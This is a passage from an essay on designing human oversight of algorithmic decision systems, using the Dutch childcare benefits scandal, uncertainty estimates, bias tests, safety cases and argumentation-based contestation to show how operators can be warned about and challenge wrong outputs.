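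Authority and causal power overlap less than they seem to. A recruiter has causal power but no authority if she has a button that reverses the system's recommendation but her manager has told her never to press it. A factory worker with permission to halt a robot has authority but no causal power if the stop button is broken. Sterz and colleagues mention that overseers typically have authority, but they don't make it one of the four conditions. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's two conditions don't explicitly require the button to work.

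Self-control also differs from mental capacity. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That operator may be able to understand a warning but fail to notice it. Another operator may be alert but unable to take in six warnings at once.

The biggest difference is that only Sterz and colleagues require fitting intentions. They imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person could have causal power, knowledge and self-control, which they consider jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. They define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman therefore have a good reason to leave intentions out, since the racist overseer is accountable precisely because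 he could have done otherwise. But without a requirement about intentions, their conditions can all hold while oversight makes things worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Both lists describe a single person and barely cover the effort and risk of intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework, adds coordination between overseers who share responsibility. It also includes whether an intervention is feasible, given how often operators must intervene, how much effort it takes and how much harm a mistaken intervention could do. The Vincennes incident shows why coordination belongs on the list, since the commander of the Sides kept his doubts to himself.

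### Is it so bad if nobody is responsible?

In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs tried to rebut the main concerns about responsibility gaps, where a machine makes a mistaken decision and nobody is to blame. Munch and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that we have some reason to welcome such gaps because it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing.

This objection is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to build in defeaters. Herbert was innocent before the warning but is blameworthy if he ignores it, so the designer has given him a new way to do wrong.

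The best reply is that the company has rejected April because of her race whether or not Herbert is innocent, and a warning at least gives her a chance of a fair decision. A responsibility gap may do no harm in itself, but the wrong decision behind it does. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome gaps, and sparing Herbert the risk of blame seems a small benefit next to April's loss of a job. Organisations also sometimes fill the gap by blaming operators who had little control. Those operators bear the burden that Munch and colleagues want to spare people, without the power to avoid it.

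Victims may have a further interest in whether someone is responsible. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes such as resentment. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* similarly rejects "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. It also rejects the idea that new technical or legal tools could solve the problem on their own, which should worry anyone who expects defeaters to do so.

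The reply about April works only if defeaters lead to better decisions. If operators who saw warnings decided no better than those who didn't, designers would have made the warned operators easier to blame without helping anyone.

### When the reasons don't settle the question

An operator with access to the relevant reasons may still not know what to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, where the reasons don't make one option better than another but don't make the options equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

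Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that a system under meaningful human control should respond to normative reasons. Kozlovski objects that normative reasons often fail to settle a choice. Suppose a system recommends giving a donor organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age. The doctor can see that age favours A, but other things favour B, and she can't explain why A should come first. Kozlovski worries that someone in her position may be too perplexed to contest the recommendation.

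Precise scores wouldn't help much. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages, by weighing justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Any numbers assigned to these considerations and added up would be invented. Benefits fraud is different, because a claim either is or isn't fraudulent, even if it is hard to know which. The probabilities that help an operator judge a flagged claim have no obvious counterpart in the officer's decision.

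I think the objection limits what defeaters can do but doesn't defeat the argument for them. Kozlovski himself allows that, for accountability, it may be enough to ensure that a decision doesn't rest on clearly bad reasons. If the system ranked patient B second because it had misread a blood test, a defeater could expose the error. If the data are correct and either patient would be an acceptable choice, the output isn't wrong, and overriding it neither corrects a mistake nor makes one. Somebody still has to choose, and the doctor needs the authority to do that as much as she needs the authority to correct errors. On Ruth Chang's view, a person can create a new reason for one of two such options by committing to it.

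It does make the designer's job harder. In a case like this there are always considerations against the output, so a system that simply listed them would raise an objection every time. The doctor needs to know whether the recommendation is mistaken or is one of several acceptable choices. Some theorists think a system should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski points out that if such cases are common, the system might then be of little use.

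### Reasons that nobody foresaw

A designer also has to decide in advance which reasons the operator might need. Kuilman and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, and they illustrate the difficulty with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through irrelevant consequences, having just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

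This is a version of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in early work on artificial intelligence. A system cannot consider everything and still finish, but it misses what matters if it considers too little. Kuilman and colleagues argue that designers of modern systems face the same trade-off when they decide what data to use and what to optimise for. The world also changes after they decide, so a navigation system that has worked well for years may send drivers through a wildfire.

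Defeaters have this problem too, because a designer who picks the warnings has to guess what will be relevant. Kuilman and colleagues think automatic notices of conflict between a system and its users may not be foolproof for the same reason. As a remedy, they propose that people who use the system or are affected by it should be able to contest it, and that designers should then work out whether the fault lies in the context the system draws on, the goal it pursues or the patterns it picks up, and change the system accordingly.

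So designers can't have a duty to foresee every relevant reason, since nobody can owe the impossible. More plausibly, they have a duty to supply the defeaters they can anticipate, to let operators bring in their own reasons, and to revise the system when operators do. A driver who can see smoke doesn't need a wildfire warning, as long as she can refuse the route. But revising the system mostly helps later drivers and does nothing for the one who followed the directions before anybody objected.

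### Designers or employers?

Herbert's employer decides how many applications he reviews, how much training he gets and what happens to him if he disagrees with the system. It seems odd to place the duty on designers when so much is outside their control. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen examples of factors that help or hinder oversight. Five are features of the technology, such as intervention options and explanations. Six concern the individual, such as exhaustion and expertise, and five concern the working environment, such as job design and time pressure. The list isn't exhaustive, so the counts matter less than the paper's assessment that the technical features usually contribute to causal power and epistemic access but not to self-control or fitting intentions.

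That suggests a division of labour, since designers can do most to supply reasons and a working means of acting on them, while employers can do most about authority, time and attention. The boundary isn't sharp. Sterz and colleagues class time pressure as environmental, but one of their examples is an override option available for only a split second, which a designer could change. They also allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, so an employer's failure need not excuse the designer. The European Union's AI Act likewise gives duties to both the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them.

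Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's argument still holds despite this objection if the designer's duty covers only what the designer can influence. HireVue could attach a warning to every doubtful score, but only the employer can give recruiters time to watch the recordings. The designer is well placed, though, to know how long a proper check takes. If it takes ten minutes and a customer plans to allow two, the designer should at least tell the customer that its recruiters won't be able to contest the scores.

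## How does a designer find defeaters and show them to the operator?

Before designers can warn an operator about wrong outputs, they have to work out how the outputs could go wrong. Engineers have a standard procedure for this called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a product or process might fail, estimate how likely each failure is and what it would cause, and choose preventive measures. Traditionally they also rate how hard each failure is to detect, and multiply that rating by the ratings for severity and frequency to decide what to fix first.

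Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the procedure to the information that a system gives its users. The designer of the Vincennes's equipment would ask what happens if the equipment labels an airliner as military. People could die, so the designer would look for information that exposes the mistake, such as a timetable or a reading of whether the plane is climbing. Such defeaters make the failure easier to detect, though no less frequent. The ship had both the timetable and the reading, and the crew still missed them, so the designer also has to check whether an operator could find and read the defeater in time.

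Buijsman and Veluwenkamp name five sources of error: general inaccuracy, changes in the data, missing features, bias and spurious correlation. Most of these are forms of overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp treat them separately because each takes different information to detect. They accept that the list may be incomplete, and it omits false data in the file, such as a wrong income. Designers can often catch such errors by comparing the file with another record.

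### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply their list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. People from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The scandal contributed to the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021.

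*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, is the official account of the software. From 2013, the benefits department of the tax authority used a "risk classification model" trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard with a value for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare provider. Each month, the software used this scorecard to give every new application a score between 0 and 1, then passed the hundred riskiest to officials for manual review. A selected family could face a delay in payment and a request for documents.

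The officials did not know why the model had selected a case. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp add that managers deliberately gave them as little information as possible, so at first they saw only whether an application was suspicious. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, an official then decided whether to investigate, while the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the software's selection led straight to a manual review. In both accounts, an official could eventually examine the file. But a full check took a long time, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that officials often viewed the suspects so critically that small errors could lead to penalties.

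The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model's indicator was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship. Someone with both a Dutch and a Turkish passport would have counted as Dutch. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore misdescribe the role of nationality when they write that the model wrongly marked many people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters, and that the regulator condemned the use of dual nationality in risk models. The department's director said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, though never enough by itself to make it high. The regulator found this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the department had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, and that staff had discriminated by nationality when looking for organised fraud. Amnesty's researchers found the same "Dutch citizenship: yes/no"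 category in the model, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

The model probably doesn't explain the whole scandal. A hundred applications a month is only 1,200 a year, though the true number may be higher because the department also aimed to check every application that scored above 0.8. The National Ombudsman had already criticised the department in 2017 for being disproportionately harsh. Defeaters might have prevented some families from being wrongly selected, but they wouldn't have reduced the penalties.

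### When the system is simply inaccurate

A system that is 90% accurate gets one case in ten wrong even in normal operation. An uncertainty estimate can help the operator see which outputs to trust less. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe one method in a set of safety templates for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It trains a neural network to produce a confidence value *c* alongside its prediction *P*. During training, the software replaces *P* with *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the correct answer, before measuring the error. A low *c* reduces the error on hard cases but also incurs a penalty, so training favours low confidence only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. Because *c* isn't a probability, engineers have to test which values indicate a likely error, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

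In conformal prediction, designers set aside *n* past cases with known outcomes and compute a score for each, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and use the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as a threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the list is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α.

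With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, any label with a probability of at least 0.3 goes on the list. A claim with an estimated 80% chance of fraud gets only the label "fraudulent", but a claim at 55% gets both "fraudulent" and "honest". A list with both labels is an undercutting defeater that an operator can understand at once, because it means the system can't rule out either one.

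The guarantee is only an average over all cases. If four in five claims come from ordinary applicants and the rest from seasonal workers, a list that is right for 95% of the first group and only 70% of the second still reaches 90% overall. Designers can set a separate threshold for each group if they know which groups matter and have enough past cases from each. The known outcomes must also be correct. A benefits office usually learns the truth only about claims it has investigated, and the Dutch case shows that investigations can be badly wrong.

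Feature importance methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, so that an operator can doubt a flag that rests on something irrelevant. Relevance is easier to judge for some inputs than for others. In a complex model, the effect of age may depend on all the other inputs, so an official who sees "age" at the top of a list may not know whether to doubt the flag. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also suggest keeping a log of the features behind past mistakes, so that the software can warn the operator when the same combination recurs.

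Feature importance would have been easy to provide in the Dutch case, because the scorecard already gave each indicator a value. Officials would have seen that citizenship counted against some applicants. Uncertainty estimates might have helped, but only if the estimated uncertainty was high for the families the model wrongly selected.

An independent second source can rebut an output, as when one program reports a cat in a video and another detects barking. Bloomfield and colleagues consider five independent sensors that each have a precision and recall of 0.9, meaning that 90% of what a sensor detects is really there and that it detects 90% of what is there. A majority vote raises both figures to 0.991, but this gain depends on the sensors making independent errors. If rain degrades all five, they will probably still make different errors, and their disagreement will be visible. But if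 the training data left out a certain kind of object, all five may miss it in the same way, and the operator will see no disagreement.

For the Dutch case, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose checking whether the applicant had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for several years. The department had stepped up its checks after criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and took them home. A long tax record is good evidence against that kind of fraud. However, the model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, and a parent who has paid taxes for ten years can still misstate her childcare hours. The record would therefore rebut an accusation of fraud but not the model's output. So a designer has to write down exactly what an output means before looking for evidence against it.

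### When the data have changed

A model's training data may be unrepresentative from the start, or the world may change afterwards. Let *x* be the information in a file and *y* the truth about the claim. In covariate shift, the distribution *p(x)* changes, for instance because many more seasonal workers apply. In concept drift, *p(y | x)* changes, so the same information now implies different probabilities for *y*.

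Out-of-distribution detection looks for cases unlike those in the training data. A simple version measures the distance between a new case and its nearest neighbours in the training data, and warns the operator if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of past cases. Some checks are simpler, such as a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone's camera. Subtle differences are harder to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a study that compared more than fifty confidence measures for a single task, judging depth from stereo images.

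These measures are not interchangeable. Attribution-based confidence, for example, randomly alters an input many times, mostly in the features that most influence the output, and counts how often the output stays the same. If 60 of 100 altered versions give the original answer, the confidence is 0.6. This exposes unstable outputs. But altered versions of an unfamiliar input may be just as unfamiliar and all produce the same wrong answer, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against relying on the measure to detect a new environment.

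Out-of-distribution detection can miss concept drift. If fraudsters learn to file applications that look like everybody else's, the detector won't pick them out as unusual. To notice the change, an office would have to check outcomes, for instance by investigating a few randomly chosen applications each month and comparing the results with the system's fraud flags.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write that many people who worked with the Dutch system knew the Bulgarian criminals had switched methods, but that nobody updated the model. They propose a warning for cases where Bulgarian nationality strongly affected the result. That warning could never have appeared, because the model's only information about nationality was whether an applicant was Dutch. The claim that nobody updated the model is also doubtful. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a model that kept learning from new examples,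 and it obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019. Retraining may not have solved the problem, though, especially if the new examples came from cases the model had selected.

They acknowledge that their other suggestions here are conjecture. They could not verify that the system processed any outliers, or that fraudsters first named childcare providers close to home and later switched to distant ones, which would have made a short distance evidence of honesty. Distance was one of the indicators, but that alone doesn't show whether a short or a long distance counted as a sign of fraud.

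### When the file leaves something out

Some American systems that estimated how easily a jobseeker would find work asked only for occupation, education, employment history and county. Such a system rates a jobseeker too low if she has taught herself to program, and too high if she spends hours caring for a relative, because it doesn't ask about either. An uncertainty estimate may reflect how poorly the recorded information predicts employment, but it can't identify which jobseeker has a skill that the system didn't ask about.

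The decision subject can often supply a defeater. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend that people be able to add information, and that the system show which features weighed most so that they know what to send. The subject's objection then becomes a rebutting defeater for the operator. But someone has to read the documents and check that they are genuine, and disclosing the features may teach fraudsters which indicators to avoid. The Dutch authorities kept some of their indicators secret for operational reasons.

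Dutch applicants had no chance to respond before the system marked them as suspicious. Officials often asked for documents later, but by then the payment might already have been on hold. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suppose that many families could have cleared themselves with a letter from the childcare provider or proof of address. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

The official report documents a clearer omission. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model had an indicator for citizenship but none for lawful residence or registration. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which citizens of EU countries have if they are registered with a Dutch municipality. A valid residence permit would have rebutted any suspicion that a foreign applicant was ineligible. In the scorecard for May 2018, one answer on citizenship was worth 8 points and the other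 −1, and a missing or unknown nationality also got 8. A gap in the file could therefore change someone's score, and software can detect such a gap without statistics.

### When a protected trait changes the result

Software can look for bias by changing a trait such as gender, leaving the rest of the file alone and running the model again. Researchers developed "flipsets", lists of changes that would reverse a decision, to tell people how they could get a better result. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose searching instead for changes to protected traits. They take religion, philosophy of life, political affiliation, race and gender from the Dutch constitution, and add nationality because of the regulator's ruling. The operator would see a warning if changing protected traits, alone or with small changes to other features, reversed the decision.

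In the Dutch case this is the defeater with the strongest support, provided that the software tests citizenship rather than second nationality. Removing a second nationality would not have changed the score, but the two answers for citizenship on the 2018 scorecard were nine points apart. Suppose that officials reviewed everyone with at least 60 points. A foreign applicant with 64 points would have had 55 as a Dutch citizen and avoided review, whereas one with 80 would have had 71 and still faced it. A flipset would produce a warning only for the first applicant, even though foreign citizenship added nine points to both scores. It would be better to show the change in the score as well.

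Officials could hardly have discovered this by asking. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The department's director conceded in April 2019 that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

Changing only a protected trait doesn't expose a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that correlates with that trait. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code that correlates with nationality or ethnicity. If the software changes the nationality in a file but leaves the postal code, any bias that comes through the postal code stays hidden.

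Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that can find some proxies, because it varies all the inputs. It searches for an invented applicant who closely resembles the real one but gets a very different result. For an actual applicant *a* and a synthetic applicant *s*, the fairness score is

*F(a, s) = f(d_in(a, s)) − d_out(P(a), P(s))*

*d_in* measures how much the two applicants differ, *f* converts this into the largest acceptable difference between their results, and *d_out* is the actual difference between the results *P(a)* and *P(s)*. The monitor keeps altering the synthetic applicant to find the lowest score it can before time runs out. It then divides that score by the acceptable difference and shows the overseer the answer and the synthetic applicant. If the acceptable difference is 5 points and the actual difference is 15, the overseer sees (5 − 15)/5 = −2. Any negative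 number means the system treated the applicant unfairly by the chosen standard.

In their hypothetical example, a university employee called Unica oversees software that scores 4,096 applicants to a PhD programme. Three get a negative fairness score, including Alexa, who faces rejection. Her synthetic counterpart does far better, although he differs only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers. Unica investigates and learns that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which isn't true of the other university. The software doesn't use race as an input, so there was no racial category for a flipset to change. The monitor also leads Unica to an applicant with an undeservedly good score, whom she rejects.

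The monitor can miss unfair treatment if it runs out of time, so a positive number is weaker evidence than a negative one. It can also raise a false alarm by comparing a real person with an implausible one. Most importantly, somebody has to choose *f* and the two measures of difference, and Biewer and colleagues say that choosing a suitable standard is an open research problem.

Some tests are more useful before release than in operation, because a bias that is obvious across thousands of cases may be invisible in a single case. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients and designed an experiment to show that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. They needed public records requests and months of negotiation to get the model, but its designers could have run the same experiment at any time.

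### When the correlation means nothing

The last source of error is a correlation that doesn't reflect any causal link. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a 2016 system for predicting criminality from pictures of faces. The lack of scientific support for a causal link between faces and criminality is an undercutting defeater, but it applies to every output. An operator who took it seriously would have no reason to use the system, so the right response is to withdraw it or never build it.

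Buijsman and Veluwenkamp knew of no ready-made tool for detecting spurious correlations, and advised designers to consult the scientific literature first. Tests on data from another place or period can help, because an accidental correlation may disappear there. A correlation that persists may still be spurious if the same prejudice shaped both datasets. They left this source of defeaters out of their analysis of the Dutch case because it didn't seem to apply.

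### The same list for hiring

A company that scores recorded job interviews could go through the same five sources.

| Source of error | Possible defeater for the recruiter | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | A notice that the score is uncertain, or an exceptionally good reference | The company never learns how rejected candidates would have performed |
| Changed data | A notice that few past candidates resemble this one | The job may change while the candidates look the same |
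| Missing features | A candidate's account of skills that the interview didn't cover | Someone has to read and check it |
| Bias | A recommended man with the same qualifications as a rejected woman | It is harder to change gender in a video than in a form |
| Spurious correlation | Evidence that facial expressions don't reveal the trait in question | It counts against every score |

Defeaters could help recruiters decide which recordings to watch. A recruiter with one free hour can't review forty interviews but might have time for the four whose scores came with a warning. The company could also interview a few randomly chosen low-scoring candidates, which would give it some of the missing information about wrongful rejections.

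### From the safety case to the screen

Designers of safety-critical systems may already have a list of defeaters. Before release, engineers often write a safety case, an assurance case about safety. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) compare defeaters of the safety case's argument to hazards, and want engineers to search for and document them just as systematically. Suppose a team trusts its method for judging test results because the method worked on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed, that earlier success may not be evidence that the method works for the new version, and the argument has an undercutting defeater.

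Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

*[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]*

where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for counterevidence. A fraud flag that appears on 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones scores 0.78, but the same flag among seasonal workers, at 50% and 40%, scores 0.11. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would settle for rough judgements such as "low" or "high". They consider a case complete when the team has dealt with every doubt it found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain, as long as the team knows about them and has made a conscious decision to accept them. Those are natural candidates for warnings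 in operation.

Language models can help with the search. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 individual claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. They gave it no example defeaters. Human analysts had recorded 103 defeaters for the first case and 20 for the second. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched over a third and missed fewer than 15%. For the drone, it also suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked, including interference from attacking birds. It often missed doubts about unstated assumptions, such as whether the collider's engineers were monitoring the right signal.

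GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its misses are weak evidence of what current models would overlook. The main test measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not how much time analysts would lose on bad suggestions. Gohar and Lutz note that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched.

One claim about the drone was that its battery had enough charge for the mission. One defeater for this claim was that the battery monitor might be inaccurate. Engineers can reduce this doubt before release by calibrating the monitor. During each flight, the software could also compare the monitor's reading with the charge expected from the flight time and load, and warn the pilot if the two diverge. The warning would turn a general doubt about the design into an undercutting defeater for a particular reading.

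Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard that could supply such warnings. An environment guard checks whether conditions suit the system, a health guard checks its internal state for signs of trouble, and a behaviour guard checks whether its inputs and outputs stay within set limits. These guards trigger automatic responses, such as slowing a vehicle down. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the human side out of scope, but the same signals could go to an operator.

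Guards have defeaters too. A guard may depend on the same data as the sensor it checks and fail with it. It may take too long, or become outdated as conditions change. A guard that intervenes too often can make the wider system less safe. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards because conventional software is easier to verify. Guards also can't resolve every doubt in a safety case. If engineers doubt that they are monitoring the right signal, no reading of that signal will resolve the doubt, and they may have to restrict where people use the system.

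### What to show, when and in what order

To avoid overwhelming officials, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would show defeaters only for applications that the system marks as suspicious. This makes sense in the Dutch case, where wrong suspicions did the most damage, but officials would get no warning when the system cleared a fraudulent application. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour may be worse than a false alarm, a designer might reasonably attach warnings to negative results instead.

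The designer also has to decide how strong a defeater must be before the system shows it to the operator. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not set this threshold but expect it to vary with the stakes, since a missile strike calls for more certainty than rejecting a job candidate. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms.

A useful warning gives the operator something to check. For a benefits official, "this score would be nine points lower for a Dutch citizen" identifies the problem, and "the applicant has a valid residence permit" supplies a fact she can verify, while "low confidence" gives her little information. The display should also show whether the model has already used the information, so that she doesn't count it twice. If there is no warning, she needs to know whether the software checked for defeaters and found none or never checked.

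Warnings have to reach the operator before they commit to a decision. A benefits office, for example, has to see them before it stops a payment. Each warning should also appear next to the output it concerns, unlike the altitude reading on the Vincennes.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp don't propose an order for showing defeaters. A designer could reasonably start with those that could change the decision most and are quickest to check. For a foreign applicant suspected of being ineligible, the residence permit would come first, then the effect of citizenship on the score, then any general uncertainty. Warnings with a common cause belong together, because an official may otherwise take an outlier warning and a low-confidence warning as two independent reasons for doubt when both reflect the same unusual file. Researchers would still have to test whether operators decide better with this arrangement.

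The display should also offer a next step, especially when an official has only undercutting defeaters. Even a strong rebutting defeater may not justify immediate approval, because fraudsters could learn to imitate it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that sending such applications to another person for review may be better than letting the first official approve them.

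## Can a machine be built to take up an objection and give way?

A recruiter can override a hiring system by changing "reject" to "interview", but this does not change how the software treats the next applicant. She could achieve more by entering her reason, for instance that the rejected applicant's employment gap was parental leave, if the system could work out what follows from it. The system might then change its recommendation or show her a fact that counts against her objection.

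In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes several steps between overruling a system and changing how it decides. Suppose factory software recommends replacing a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The plant operator can reject the recommendation and leave the software as it is. She can also raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a fault, then rerun old cases to see whether the software would still have caught the pumps that failed. Herrmann wants such interventions to be temporary, so that the system returns to normal even if the operator forgets to switch it back. This limits the damage from a bad correction, but it also means that a good one expires unless somebody makes it permanent.

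*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists what a system and its challenger need. The system must be able to explain itself and to revise its decisions when an objection succeeds. The challenger needs grounds for objecting, and the two need a way to exchange explanations and objections. In the paper's example, a bank's rules refuse a loan to anyone who has taken a career break. Someone could object to one refusal, to the way the rules led to it, or to the rules as a whole. The remedy might require rewriting the rules to exempt breaks for training or parental leave, rather than just reversing one refusal.

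### How a graph settles an exchange

Computational argumentation is one way to let software process an objection. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes it as drawing inferences from a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges show which arguments attack or support others. The simplest version, introduced by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, uses only attacks and ignores the content of the arguments.

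The grounded set contains the arguments that can be accepted on a cautious reading of the graph. To find it, the software accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then ignores the rejected arguments and repeats the procedure until nothing changes. Formally, a set *S* defends an argument if *S* attacks all of that argument's attackers. If *F(S)* is the set of all arguments that *S* defends, the grounded set is the smallest *S* for which *F(S) = S*.

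Suppose that a hiring system recommends rejecting an applicant because of an employment gap, and the recruiter objects.

| New argument | Grounded set | Does the reason for rejection stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the employment gap is a reason to reject | {A} | Yes |
| B: the gap was parental leave (attacks A) | {B} | No |
| C: the leave dates don't fit the gap (attacks B) | {A, C} | Yes |
| D: someone mistyped the dates (attacks C) | {B, D} | No |

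In the last row, nothing attacks D, so the software accepts it and rejects C. B then has no attacker left, so the software accepts B and rejects A. The exchange removed a reason for rejecting the applicant but did not supply a reason for hiring her.

If two documents gave different dates and neither was more credible, C and D would attack each other. Every argument would then have an attacker, so the grounded set would be empty. The company would need a rule for such cases, such as rejecting no one unless A is in the grounded set.

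Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, propose running such exchanges as formal dialogues. Each new argument reverses whether the decision stands, and the side that can't answer loses. Either side may begin with a bare assertion, but must give a reason if the other side asserts the opposite. Claims read directly from the system's input are usually the strongest, but someone can still dispute them if the input contains an error, such as a mistyped date. In the paper, the challenger is the person affected by the decision, though an operator could take that role if she had the facts. A recruiter would probably have to ask the applicant for the leave dates, and if time ran out, the recruiter would lose the exchange even if she was right.

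Defeasible logic handles similar exchanges with rules that allow exceptions. The philosopher Donald Nute's version has strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which hold unless something blocks them. A third kind, called defeaters in a narrower sense than Pollock's, can block a conclusion but never establish one. "An employment gap normally counts against an applicant" is a defeasible rule. "If the gap was parental leave, it may not count against her" is a defeater, since it blocks the rejection without recommending the applicant. A ranking settles conflicts between rules. Once the company has added the exception, it applies to later applicants too.

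### Strong and weak objections

The grounded set treats every attack as decisive, although a leave certificate is better evidence than a guess. Quantitative versions give each argument a base score between 0 and 1, then lower it for attacks and raise it for support. Under a method called DF-QuAD, an argument with base score *v₀* and a single attacker of strength *v* ends up with strength

*v₀*(1 − *v*)

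Suppose the base scores of A, B, C and D are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. As B, C and D are added in turn, A's strength goes from 0.80 to 0.08, then to 0.58 and finally to 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the reason for rejection holds or fails at the same points as before. But C doesn't fully restore A, because B keeps some of its strength.

An operator can use the same arithmetic to decide where to direct her objection. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* studies which changes to base scores would produce a desired result. With C in place, raising B's base score could not bring A below 0.5, since even a base score of 1 would leave B at 0.3 and A at 0.56. Lowering C's base score below about 0.58 would be enough. The recruiter should therefore check the dates, since more proof that the applicant took leave won't be enough. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025)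 instead adjusts the weights of the attacks and supports, which changes how relevant one argument is to another rather than how credible it is.

These calculations also show a user which number to alter to get the answer she wants. A company could reduce this risk by requiring evidence for every change to a score.

### Winning an argument that decides nothing

If a neural network scores the applicant and the software then builds a graph to explain the score, the recruiter can refute that explanation without changing the score, because the network never used the graph. Leofante and colleagues therefore want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation would show the recruiter what to object to, but the network would still need some way to change.

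One option is to let users alter the network. Leofante and colleagues describe a tool called FIND, which shows users the words associated with parts of a text classifier. Users can disable the parts they object to, and the classifier is then trained further to work without them. This changes the classifier's actual behaviour, but retraining is a slow way to settle a dispute about one applicant.

A system can also compute its decision from the graph. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests arguments and a separate program works out which of them stand. When a user adds an argument or changes a strength, the program recalculates the whole graph.

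*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system of this kind, ArgEval, and tests it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each one, it writes arguments for and against, gives them base scores and states when they apply. One argument applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general functioning. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The software removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD calculates a score for each treatment from the rest.

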